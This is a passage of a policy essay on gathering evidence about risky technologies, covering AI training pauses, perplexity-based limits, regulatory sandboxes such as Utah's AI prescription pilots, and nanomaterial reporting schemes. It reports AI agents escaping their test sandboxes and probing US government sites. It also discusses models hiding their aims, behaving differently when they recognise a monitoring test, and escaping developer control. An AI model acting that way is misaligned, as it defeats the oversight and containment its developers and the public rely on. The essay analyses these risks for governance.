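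OpenAI stopped training again and said in its technical report that it would wait until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and done more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. In a vaguer statement, quoted by Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, it promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The company resumed after barring internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. It announced the restart on 23 October, but Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) dates it to 1 October, after an 11-day pause.

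These pauses gave OpenAI time to repair specific faults. But the most useful evidence about the first repairs came after that pause ended, when an agent got past them. OpenAI could have found this weakness earlier only by testing the new controls with a capable model during the pause. Requiring red-teaming before the second restart was therefore an improvement.

In the second pause, according to one of OpenAI's safety staff, the company stopped "all inference" for its most capable models, which means it was not running them at all. That is safer, but it prevents experiments on the models that caused the concern, much as the American rules on recombinant DNA delayed the experiments meant to measure the risk. Testers could attack a sandbox with a weaker model, but they might miss a way out that a stronger one would find. An order to pause training should specify whether researchers may still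 run the newest models, and in what kind of isolation.

### Perplexity as a limit

Altman and Brockman's preferred metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed it a week earlier and published the company's figures. Under his plan, companies would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a set milestone.

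A language model reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the n tokens that actually came next, its loss is −(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ)/n. Its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and better models have lower perplexity. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight tokens.

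A developer can measure perplexity throughout pretraining, the first stage of training, so it can stop before crossing a limit, whereas many tests of dangerous abilities need a finished model. Limits on perplexity also have an advantage over limits on computing power, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computers. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) preferred perplexity for this reason but doubted that it was exactly the right measure.

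Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's figures in reply and offered to collaborate. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) argues that the measure, though an excellent research tool, has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Perplexity does not depend on reinforcement learning, a stage after pretraining in which developers reward a model for good answers or completed tasks. A limit on perplexity might therefore push companies towards more reinforcement learning, even though this was among the activities that OpenAI suspended in September.

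Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives a rough estimate of how much progress such a limit would not stop. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity before their later training, scores on a general index of capabilities rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models (95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%). If that also held for the leading companies, a limit would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts it would hold exactly, because companies under a limit would put more effort into the remaining ways to improve.

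Perplexity could show when a company should stop but not when it may continue, which would require a test of the company's monitoring. Outside testers could plant rule-breaking actions among an agent's normal work and count how many the monitors caught. By the rule of three used earlier for rare harms, the monitors would have to catch all of 300 planted violations to show, with 95% confidence, that they miss fewer than one in a hundred. The result would cover only the kinds of violation the testers had thought of, and a model that recognised the exercise might behave differently. Even so, a company could fail this test, and no one can yet say that about the milestone in OpenAI's proposal.

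### What existing models could teach

Amodei now gives a very different answer to his own question about how to use the time. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. But he wants to slow development without stopping it, and in November he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

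Evaluators are short of time. METR had only ten business days with one of Anthropic's models, and the results of the biology trial with novices came out at least six months after it ended. At the rate of improvement the UN panel estimates, the tasks that models can do become roughly two to three times as complex in six months. During a pause on more capable models, the results of such a trial would still describe the best models when officials read them. This is a better reason for a pause than giving researchers more time, because more funding can't keep results from going out of date. It also suggests that the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have been too short to recruit for, run and publish even one such trial.

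Much of the other research doesn't require a pause. Companies can let outsiders study existing models now, and Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's. A pause on training could free up computing power and skilled staff for safety research, but companies might use both to serve more customers instead. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how the company divides its computing power among uses. An agreement to pause could require every participant to publish such figures and to spend a set share on named studies.

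### Risks of models that nobody has built

Amodei's comparison with bacteria is also an argument against a pause today. If the dangerous systems have not been built yet, researchers may spend two years studying present models and learn little about the dangerous ones. Developers can't learn how a stronger model would hide its aims from them by studying one too weak to do so. No pause, however long, would let researchers measure how often superintelligent systems would escape control.

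Researchers can still find out whether their methods keep working as models improve. They could develop a monitoring method on models from 2024, predict how well it would work on those from 2025 and 2026, and then check. If it failed, there would be little reason to trust it on the next generation. Success would be weaker evidence, since the next model might differ in some new way, but that is a reason to take small steps and test after each. It is harder to see how studying present models could ever produce the consensus that the 2025 statement requires, so that ban might last indefinitely. People who think superintelligence would probably be disastrous may not mind, but they would then need to justify the ban as protection rather than as a way to produce evidence.

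Capability might also jump when a halt ends. Suppose the computing power available for training one model doubles every six months. After a year's halt, developers could train a model with four times as much computing power before evaluators had seen one trained with twice as much. The jump would be larger because existing models can help to design better training methods during the halt. Governments could reduce it by raising the limit one doubling at a time and requiring tests at each step, but companies that had already waited a year would press to skip steps. Governments could also restrict how much AI research existing models may do. Amodei's November outline for a law includes "speed limits" meant to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

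### Rivals and secret training

The political obstacle to a pause is competition. After OpenAI's second pause, President Trump said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China and intended to stay ahead. Altman and Brockman say the September pause really hurt OpenAI's competitive position. In the earlier worked example, a halt was not worthwhile, even with a perfect study, if the chance that a rival would release the same technology exceeded 72%.

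A longer halt would make this problem more serious. OpenAI's two pauses took about 25 days in total, and it is still one of the leading developers. Since openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones, a country could perhaps halt for a few months on its own without falling behind, but the extra year or two that Amodei wants would probably require agreement with China. The evidence would still have some value even if rivals continued. A study showing that a common monitoring method fails would interest the Chinese government too. Condon reports that Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in September to share information on AI dangers.

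A pause may be harder to enforce than to agree on. Outsiders can easily see when a company releases a model, but not when it trains one. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work. They noted that the cost of building it falls each year.

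The best reply is that a temporary limit on a few companies needs much less surveillance than a permanent worldwide ban. Evaluators working inside a company could check whether it had started a forbidden training run, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. They would need access, which Anthropic has so far granted voluntarily. Amodei treats verification in authoritarian countries as a serious problem. Secret training would weaken the protection a pause gives more than the evidence it produces, because studies of existing models are just as valid if someone is cheating elsewhere.

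Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to any self-regulation by the industry and notes that Amodei proposed slowing down while his company was ahead. A company in the lead may well prefer rules that hold every company in its current position. That incentive is a good reason for someone other than the companies to choose the tests and judge the results, but it doesn't make the tests less informative.

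### How AI compares with earlier halts

Biologists halted recombinant DNA research in 1974 partly because there were few enough of them to agree. The same is roughly true of frontier AI in the United States, where the Senate negotiators' bill would cover perhaps three companies. According to Karpf, Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September plan. But the companies may need government help to coordinate legally, and Chinese developers would have to join any long halt. Biologists who cheated would also have been exposed when they published, but an AI company can profit from a model that it keeps secret.

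Researchers can only partly test the hazards in containment. They can use harmless laboratory tasks to study how AI might help people make biological weapons. But when they test agents that break out of their test environments, the containment itself may fail, as OpenAI's did twice in three months. Cutting off the internet helps, but it also makes a test less like real use.

Private money pays for most frontier AI, so no public funder can enforce a halt as the NIH could with its grant holders. A government would probably need a law. The AI Futures Project claims that the US government could already require companies to slow down "with essentially no further preparation", but a reader of its blog replied that no law lets anyone do this. Senators are drafting legislation for a power to block releases, which suggests that the reader is at least partly right.

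Another condition is that somebody must be waiting for the result, and that bill could meet it. A developer whose model was blocked would want an answer as much as the companies that hoped to sell modified crops in Britain did. To make use of that motivation, the senators would need to specify which test result lifts the block and how soon officials must decide. Without those details, officials could hold a model back for years, as European ministers did with new crops, and learn almost nothing about it.

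## Pilots and regulatory sandboxes

A halt keeps a technology from everyone until it has been studied, whereas a pilot lets some people use it in the meantime. A regulatory sandbox allows pilots that existing rules would otherwise prevent. (The sandboxes that OpenAI's agents escaped from in 2026 were sealed-off computing environments, which are unrelated.) In the earlier worked example, a pilot that risked 1% of the possible loss was worth almost as much as a halt with a perfect study. But the example assumed that the pilot would show whether the technology was hazardous, and few regulators have designed their pilots to do that.

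### How a sandbox works

Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), opened the first regulatory sandbox to applicants in June 2016. According to its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017), a firm had to be carrying out or supporting financial business in the UK, have a genuinely new product with an identifiable benefit to consumers, need the sandbox, and be ready to start testing.

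The FCA then chose how to relax the rules. Most often it gave a start-up a restricted authorisation, which let the firm do business only up to the volume in its test plan. It could also waive particular rules, give the firm individual guidance on how the rules applied, or send a letter promising not to take enforcement action.

In return, firms accepted safeguards, some of them written for a single test. Firms that sent money abroad using digital currencies had to guarantee full refunds if the money went missing. One firm that gave automated financial advice sent customers their report straight away, but told them not to act on it until they received a second message, while a qualified adviser checked the advice. This let the firm test its whole system on real customers without anyone following bad advice.

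Tests lasted about six months, and an FCA case officer helped each firm design its test. Many firms mainly wanted to know whether customers would buy the product and whether the technology worked. The FCA mentions a comparison group in only one test, in which bank customers who used a savings app saved significantly more than similar customers who did not.

Every firm also needed an exit plan to close the test at any point with as little harm to customers as possible. One firm used its plan because too few people had signed up. At the end of the test, firms sent the FCA a final report and could apply for full authorisation. The public got less information than the FCA, mainly the names of the accepted firms and the FCA's summary of the first year.

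### What British firms gained

The FCA received 146 applications for the first two rounds of its sandbox. It accepted 50 firms, of which 41 had tested or were still testing their products when its report came out. The other nine never started, some because they could not find a partner firm. About 90% of the firms that finished testing in the first round were moving towards a wider launch, and at least 40% had received investment during or after their tests. The FCA presented these figures as signs of success, but a reader can't tell how much the sandbox contributed without knowing how similar firms did outside it.

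*Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020), a study from the Bank for International Settlements, compares firms that had just entered the FCA's sandbox with firms that would enter later. This was possible because the FCA admitted firms in rounds, accepting 118 of 375 applicants over five rounds by mid-2019. Since the FCA eventually admitted every firm in the comparison, the study avoids much of the difference between the firms the FCA accepts and those it rejects.

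Over the two years after entering the sandbox, firms raised about 15% more capital, or roughly $700,000, than later entrants. Their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%. The economists found almost the same 15% difference when they compared sandbox firms with similar firms that never entered. In that comparison, 75% of sandbox firms were still operating, compared with 60% of the others.

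These results are good, but firms did not enter at random. A firm might apply just when its product is ready, and would then have attracted investors anyway. The FCA could have removed most of this doubt by drawing lots among equally suitable applicants to decide who went first. It also doesn't publish the names of the firms it rejects, so outsiders can't compare firms that narrowly got in with those that narrowly missed.

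The bigger limitation is that the study measured investment, and investors may fund a company whose product is bad for its customers. Cornelli and colleagues acknowledge that it was too early to measure any benefit to consumers.

### What regulators learned

In *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), law professor Hilary Allen reviews ten years of these schemes and argues that they have helped participating firms but shown almost nothing about whether regulation improved. Allen thinks the design makes this likely. Firms volunteer for a sandbox, so regulators learn nothing there about firms that built their products to comply with existing law, or about firms that insist the law doesn't apply to them. Regulators may well need to worry most about the second group.

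She also expects regulators to become too friendly with the firms they admit. An agency that has picked a firm and spent months helping it will want it to succeed, and may be reluctant to tell other agencies about problems. Sandboxes are also expensive. In a 2019 report she cites, from a United Nations adviser and a Cambridge research centre, almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the resources their sandboxes would need. The same report concluded that regulators could answer most of the questions raised in sandbox tests without testing on real customers. An office that advises firms might teach officials as much for less money, without relaxing anyone's legal protection.

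Economists studied fundraising because it is easy to count, but hardly anyone has tried to measure what regulators learned. The FCA's first report does contain some findings about regulation. Banks refused accounts to what appeared to be whole categories of firms, especially those that used digital currencies or wanted to handle payments. A start-up could hardly test a new kind of insurance on a small scale, because it first had to meet the requirements for becoming an insurer. Allen could fairly answer that a few conversations with start-ups would have revealed both problems. The FCA said it would use such lessons in making policy, but its report doesn't name a rule that it changed because of them.

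But officials can't learn from an advice office whether customers will read a warning, or whether patients will tell a chatbot about their other medicines. They have to watch what people do. Volunteers are also a biased sample, which makes them a poor basis for estimating how often a whole industry makes a mistake, but one volunteer is enough to show that a particular mistake can happen.

In Canada, temporary sandbox terms more or less became the rules without anyone showing that they worked. Allen cites research by Douglas Sarro on the country's securities regulators, who wrote special terms for cryptocurrency trading platforms in their sandbox and kept using them long after the platforms had nominally left. Sarro found that the regulators mostly acted on risks that resembled familiar ones or had already hurt consumers badly enough to attract attention.

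In 2024 Britain opened a sandbox whose main purpose is to change the law. A 2023 act lets the Treasury modify legislation for firms that test new ways of trading and settling digital securities, and make the changes permanent after reporting to Parliament. In principle this is the best answer to Allen, because the law provides a way for the results to inform later decisions, which the original sandbox lacked.

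### AI sandboxes in Europe and the United States

The European Union's AI Act requires each member state to have at least one AI sandbox, alone or jointly with others. The Union moved the deadline from 2 August 2026 to August 2027 when it postponed other parts of the Act. Authorities can't fine a company under the Act for what it does in the sandbox if it follows the agreed plan and their guidance in good faith, but the company still has to compensate anyone it harms.

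The Act handles publication better than most schemes, but not well enough. National authorities must publish yearly reports, or summaries of them, covering incidents and lessons. The reports may also suggest changes to the Act. A report on an individual test becomes public only if both the company and the authority agree. A company whose product failed is unlikely to agree, so outsiders may mostly read about the successes.

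Spain set up its sandbox by decree in November 2023, before the EU AI Act was final. In 2025 it chose 12 systems for uses that the Act treats as high-risk. The companies tried to meet the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management and documentation before those requirements applied, and they got no exemption from the rules. The Spanish AI agency then published guides for other companies. The pilot tested the law more than the products. That was sensible, since companies can follow a duty only if they understand it, but it couldn't show whether the duties prevent harm.

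US Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. The bill would let a company ask the White House's science office to waive federal rules that hold back its AI product. A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it for up to ten years in total. An agency that missed its deadline to respond would be treated as having no objection, and the White House could overrule an agency that objected. Companies would have to describe the risks and report harmful incidents, and the White House could recommend that Congress amend or repeal the waived rules.

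Consumer groups objected that the bill would let companies experiment on the public and weaken the agencies that protect it. Supporters answered that old rules block useful products for no good reason, which is sometimes true, and that waivers would show which ones. That might work, but only if somebody compared outcomes with and without the rule. The bill is also set up to find rules that are too strict, and would rarely reveal that one was too weak. Ten years is a long time for a test, and a company that had built its business around a waiver for that long would fight hard to keep it.

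### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah probably has the most informative AI sandbox so far. The state legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office studies how people in Utah use AI, recommends changes to the law, and can adjust how a rule applies to one product for a limited time. To do this, it needs the agreement of the agency that normally enforces the rule. The Utah Code also requires a report before 30 November each year on the sandbox's findings and recommended legislation.

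In January 2026, Utah let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions. A patient picks a previously prescribed medicine from a list of about 190, answers some questions and pays $4. The state agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against the company if it kept to the contract (Mello, 2026, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*). The AI can't start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew controlled substances (ACDIS, *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*). The company also excluded all injectable medicines.

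Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes a plan for physicians employed by Doctronic to review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the pharmacy received anything, and the next 1,000 afterwards. The AI would then work by itself and call a clinician when its own rules required it. Mondaq's *The chatbot will see you now* describes the second stage as a random check of about 10% of prescriptions. The difference matters because a clean result from checking 10% of 1,000 prescriptions would rule out only error rates above about 3%, while a clean result from checking all of them could rule out rates above 0.3%.

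Doctronic entered the pilot with weak evidence that its AI could handle prescription renewals. It had told regulators that the AI's treatment plans matched those of physicians in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, Deseret News (2026) reported. But urgent care patients have a new problem to describe, while someone renewing a blood pressure medicine may feel fine even when a blood test would show that the dose is damaging their kidneys.

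The state's medical board learned of the pilot only after the agreement was in place, and in April, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to stop it. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing and Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), calling each agreement a controlled test and pointing out that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. In July, the Associated Press reported that five AI specialists oversaw the pilot and none was a doctor (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). The state later set up a working group with the board. It would have been better to involve the board before January, when its members could still have said what they wanted the pilot to measure.

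### What the renewals showed

In May, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing physicians agreed 91% of the time. When the first physician wanted more information, a second looked at the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two thought the renewal was appropriate. The AI referred the remaining 28% of requests to a clinician, and reviewers thought 31% of those referrals were too cautious.

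The 97% is less impressive than it looks, because the AI needed approval from only one of two doctors. If the first doctors had objected at random, the second doctors would have approved about 91% of the cases the first had objected to, and the combined figure would have been about 99%. The second doctors approved only about two thirds of those cases. Unless they were deferring to their colleagues, many of the objections must have been about real problems. The most useful number in the results is therefore the 3% of cases that neither doctor would approve.

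In October the Utah public radio station KUER published data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project had obtained. According to Nonalgorithmic, patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. Two physicians disagreed with the AI over safety in 13 of the reviewed renewals. That is more than 2% if reviewers looked only at the renewals the AI completed, but about 0.6% if they looked at every request. The higher rate would be alarming for a service that hopes to expand to other states, while the lower one might be no worse than ordinary practice, and we can't tell which is right without knowing how many renewals were reviewed. It is also unclear what happened to the other 1,700 or so requests.

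Doctronic reported no adverse events, which could mean that the renewals were safe or that nobody followed the patients for long enough to see harm. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, listed ways a renewal can go wrong, including an overdue laboratory test, a new side effect or an interaction with a medicine that another doctor has added. Some of these problems would take months to hurt anyone.

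The reviewing physicians could miss the same problems as the AI because they judged each case on the information it had collected. Researchers noted in JAMA Internal Medicine in August that public documents did not show that the system had access to patients' laboratory results or doctors' notes. If a patient forgot to mention a failing kidney, the AI and both physicians could wrongly agree on the renewal. High agreement is good evidence that the AI reasons much as doctors do from the same facts, but it does not show that those facts are sufficient.

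In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy weighed whether to require access to patients' health records. It compared the information available in the pilot with what clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. That is the right comparison because busy doctors also renew prescriptions without looking at everything. But the comparison requires data on how often those doctors make mistakes, which the pilot did not collect.

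Utah acted on some of what it learned from the pilot. Slides from the State of Utah list several changes, including removing one drug, improving the requirements on health records, clarifying the terms on liability and adding outside checks of the company's data. Ten volunteer clinicians were doing these checks in October. The changes came within months, much faster than a legislature could have made them, and they are a better argument for sandboxes than anything in the FCA's first report.

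The state has been less reliable about measuring what it set out to measure. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* said that officials were tracking safety, costs, satisfaction, and whether patients got their medicines on time and took them, and that they would publish the findings. The state's later status page, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, says that the state and the company jointly adjusted the data collection during the pilot. There can be good reasons for that. But Doctronic justified the pilot by pointing to patients who stop taking their medicines, and agreement between an AI and a doctor can't show whether more patients kept taking their medicines.

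### What 500 acne patients can show

On 5 October 2026, Utah let an AI from the company Nolla Health write new prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The AI chooses from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

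Suppose the physicians find no harmful prescriptions among the first 100 patients. By the rule of three described earlier, this rules out a rate above about 3% with 95% confidence. If they find none among the first 500, the limit falls to about 0.6%. At a rate just under that limit, 50,000 patients would still receive almost 300 harmful prescriptions. The next table gives the chance that a pilot of each size would include no cases of a given harm.

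| True rate of the harm | Chance of no case in 100 patients | Chance of no case in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 500 | 82% | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 95% |

Five hundred patients are enough to reveal a common error but probably too few to reveal a harm that affects one patient in a thousand. Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand takes 3,000 patients. If physicians checked 20 patients in each weekly sample, reaching that number would take almost three years, but the agreement with Nolla runs for only 12 months.

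The pilot would rule out even less for smaller groups of patients. Some acne creams are a bad choice for pregnant women, for example, but if 25 of the 500 patients were pregnant, finding no problems among them would rule out only rates above about 11%. A review that looked only at prescriptions would also miss other harms, however many prescriptions it covered. Acne can be a sign of a hormonal disorder, which a doctor might notice in an appointment but a short questionnaire might miss. Antibiotic creams can breed resistant bacteria, which may harm people who never used the service. Patients may also learn which answers get them the cream they want, but probably not in the first few weeks.

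The pilot can still be worthwhile, because most mistakes with acne cream are mild, patients can stop using it, and a doctor sees every early prescription before the patient does. But given these numbers, the state shouldn't treat reaching the 500th patient as proof of safety.

The contract with Nolla also suggests that officials had learned from Doctronic. Doctronic's terms of service capped damages and sent disputes to private arbitration, according to the article in JAMA Internal Medicine. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms to limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm, and allows it to give data to state-vetted outside auditors for statistical checks.

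On 24 November the office published a draft bill on AI in medicine, which Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) summarises. A system that acts without "meaningful review" by a clinician could operate only under a sandbox agreement, and no agreement could waive liability for malpractice. Under the draft, review isn't meaningful if the clinician checks only a sample or checks after the patient has the result, so Nolla's second and third stages wouldn't meet the standard.

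This is the closest any AI sandbox has come to producing a general rule. Nobody has documented that the pilots' results shaped the draft, but it addresses several problems that critics had raised about the pilots. One gap is that such systems would need temporary agreements indefinitely, and the summary mentions no finding that would let a system leave the sandbox. Utah could end up using temporary terms in place of permanent rules, as Canada's securities regulators did.

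### Making a pilot informative

Utah could have learned much more from the same number of patients by adding a comparison group. The state could have assigned each of Doctronic's renewal requests at random to the AI or an ordinary clinician, then asked independent doctors with the full medical records to judge the decisions without knowing who had made them. If clinicians make a serious mistake in 2% of renewals, a standard calculation shows that about 1,140 requests in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting an AI that makes twice as many. The two groups would have needed about 2,280 requests in total, and Doctronic received 2,317 by September. The trial would have cost more, and some patients would have waited longer for a renewal, but it would have answered the question the medical board and the company were arguing about.

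The government should also decide before the first patient signs up which outcomes to measure and which results would stop the pilot or let it expand. A patient count alone is a poor reason to relax oversight. If Utah wanted to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of acne prescriptions were harmful, it could let Nolla continue past the 500th patient only if no more than one prescription had been harmful. If officials and the company later agree to measure something else, they should publish the original list of outcomes alongside the new one.

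Publishing failures matters most, because companies have the least reason to mention them. If 20 companies test useless products and each has a 5% chance of a good result by luck, one of them will probably have something to advertise. Anyone who sees only that result, including the next regulator, will draw the wrong conclusion. Governments can prevent this by announcing every test when it begins and making publication of the final report a condition of entry, with only trade secrets and personal data removed. The AI Act instead lets companies veto publication. Some would stay away without that veto, which is a real drawback, but a sandbox full of companies that insist on hiding bad results provides little useful evidence.

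As in the worked example, even a well-designed pilot is suitable only when a failure can do little damage. An exit plan is a good practical test. If a company can explain how it would stop the trial and put things right for participants, for instance with refunds like those the FCA required, a pilot is probably reasonable. Nobody could write such a plan for an engineered virus or a self-copying AI agent, and most of the people harmed would never have agreed to take part.

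Pilots are also bad at measuring deliberate misuse, since a pilot with 500 acne patients is unlikely to include anyone trying to trick the AI into doing something dangerous. A government can still pilot the safer parts of a dangerous technology. For example, it could let a few banks use AI agents for routine paperwork and count how many planted errors the monitoring software catches. But the government would have to rely on laboratory tests and the developer's records to find out whether a frontier model would help a terrorist or escape from its developer.

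## Collecting data from companies: nanomaterials and automated vehicles

Companies already have many of the facts that governments need, and a government can ask companies to report them voluntarily or require it by law. Between 2006 and 2013, Britain and the United States tried voluntary reporting for nanomaterials, while France tried mandatory reporting. Comparing the results is about as close as policymakers are likely to get to an experiment on reporting rules.

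Nanomaterials contain particles or fibres about 1 to 100 nanometres across, whereas a human hair is about 80,000 nanometres wide. Manufacturers put them in sunscreen, paint, clothing and food packaging. A familiar substance can behave differently at this size, so older safety data may not apply. Carbon nanotubes, for example, are shaped like asbestos fibres. In 2008, University of Edinburgh researchers showed that certain kinds caused asbestos-like reactions when injected into the abdomens of mice (UK Government, 2009). Regulators wanted to know which companies made these materials, how much they made and what they knew about the hazards.

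### Britain asks for volunteers

Britain's environment department, Defra, opened a voluntary reporting scheme for nanomaterials in September 2006 and planned to run it for two years. Defra set no minimum quantity for reporting, accepted forms that companies had filled in for other governments, and didn't expect anyone to complete every field. One scientist quoted in Science Media Centre's *scientists respond to DEFRA’s nanotechnology voluntary reporting scheme* welcomed the loose format because the paperwork wouldn't deter innovation.

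Defra (2006) had considered making the scheme compulsory but decided that it lacked the evidence to justify this. This reasoning was circular, because the purpose of the scheme was to collect that evidence. Defra also promised to act quickly if it became clear during the two years that more controls were needed, but it was unlikely to learn this from companies that didn't report.

Some people who answered Defra's consultation had argued against a minimum quantity partly because the government was "unlikely to be overwhelmed by data submissions". By May 2008 Defra had received only nine submissions, seven from companies and two from universities (Bergeson, 2008, *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme*). The count reached eleven later that year. In March 2009 a Defra official said in evidence that the total for the first two years was "a dozen or so" (House of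 Lords Science and Technology Committee, 2010, *Nanotechnologies and Food*).

Companies were partly unsure what Defra wanted. Bergeson reported that a 2007 review by Defra's scientific advisers recommended making the purpose clearer and the data requests more explicit. Companies also worried about competitors. An official from the Food Standards Agency told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that drinks manufacturers would discuss new ways of adding colours with the agency but might not want to discuss them more widely. He thought regular conversations like these were at least as useful as a register. That may well be true for an official who already knows whom to call, but these conversations don't reveal companies the official has never heard of.

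*Nanotechnologies* (2010), a government summary of views on its nanotechnology strategy, concedes that weak support for the scheme, and the resulting lack of data, made it harder to decide which safety research to fund. Even so, in July 2010 a minister told the House of Lords that the government had not agreed to compulsory reporting of nanotechnology foods under development, and offered a discussion group and a public list of products instead (Parallel Parliament's *Nanotechnologies and Food* (2010)).

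Officials eventually went looking for the companies themselves. In 2012–13 the Environment Agency surveyed 268 organisations, and 66 confirmed that they made, used or distributed nanomaterials (Bergeson, *UK Creates List of Nano Stakeholders*, 2013). This was more than five times as many as had volunteered, although the industry had probably grown in the meantime. But when Cefas, a British government laboratory, surveyed suppliers of offshore chemicals about nanomaterials in 2025, it received so little data that it had to follow up with individual emails (Cefas, *nanomaterial survey follow up in 2026*, 2026).

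### The American programme and its missing 90%

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried harder to find volunteers. It contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations, and its staff promoted the programme at over 30 meetings. In the basic part, which began in January 2008, companies reported what they already knew. In the second part, they would help produce new test data.

By December 2008, 29 companies and associations had reported on 123 materials, and four companies had agreed to take part in the testing, according to EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009). More than 50 of the materials came from a single supplier of laboratory chemicals, so the total overstates how widely the industry took part.

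The agency then estimated what companies had not reported, which Defra had not done. It used a trade database and an inventory of consumer products to list nanomaterials that seemed to be on sale. Companies had not reported nearly two thirds of the chemicals on which these materials were based, and about 90% of the materials themselves. The second figure is higher because manufacturers can sell one chemical, such as titanium dioxide, as many materials with different particle sizes or coatings.

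The list was rough because it relied partly on marketing claims and included foreign suppliers whose products might never have reached the United States. But even if half of its entries didn't belong, about 80% of the materials would still have been missing.

EPA nevertheless called the programme a success so far. It had learned a good deal about which materials were in commercial use and which were still in research, and had identified several companies that had not given it the notice of new chemicals that existing law required. This last result is awkward for a voluntary scheme, because companies that came forward risked learning that they had broken the law, which made it safer to keep quiet.

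Very few submissions included toxicity studies. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, took this as confirmation that hardly any nanomaterials had been studied enough. If so, requiring companies to submit data would not have done much to fill this gap, because they can't report studies that nobody has done. British officials likewise told the House of Lords committee in 2009 that a full risk assessment was not yet possible for any nanomaterial, even after a review of research from around the world.

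The Environmental Defense Fund had also wanted the EPA to prepare compulsory rules as a backstop and to limit the basic part of the programme to six months, but the EPA did neither. In April 2009 it said that the data were too weak for any general conclusion about hazards (Pharmaceutical Business Review's *Reaction to lack of industry data contributions*). It didn't propose a compulsory rule until 2015. EPA (2015) justified it by citing gaps found six years earlier, including the agency's estimate that companies had reported only about 10% of the materials on the market.

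The EPA issued the final rule in January 2017. Manufacturers have to report the identity of each material, how much of it they make, how they make it, who might be exposed to it, and any existing data on its effects (*U.S. Federal Agency Interests and Key Considerations for New Approach Methodologies*). They report once for each material and do not have to do new tests. The voluntary programme mainly showed that companies don't volunteer information. The EPA used this evidence in a later decision, but took eight years to act on it.

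### France gets 52,000 reports

France made reporting compulsory in 2013 for anyone who makes, imports or distributes more than 100 grams of a nanomaterial in a year. It received 52,000 reports in the first five years, or about 10,000 a year. That total isn't directly comparable with the dozen reports Britain received, because French companies report every year and several companies in a supply chain may report the same material. But no plausible correction for this repetition would bring the French total down to the British level.

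The French food and health safety agency, ANSES, reviewed the register in *Nanomaterials* (2020) and found that 90% of the data describing the materials, such as particle size and surface charge, were unusable. Only 10% of the reports gave correct information on what the material was for. The agency put much of the blame on the flexibility the government had initially allowed companies to make reporting easier. It recommended ending the exemptions, asking for more information and checking what companies submitted.

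Confidentiality also made the register less useful. French rules kept many details of the substances secret, and some public health bodies that could have used the data had no access to it. ANSES wanted the government to reconsider both restrictions.

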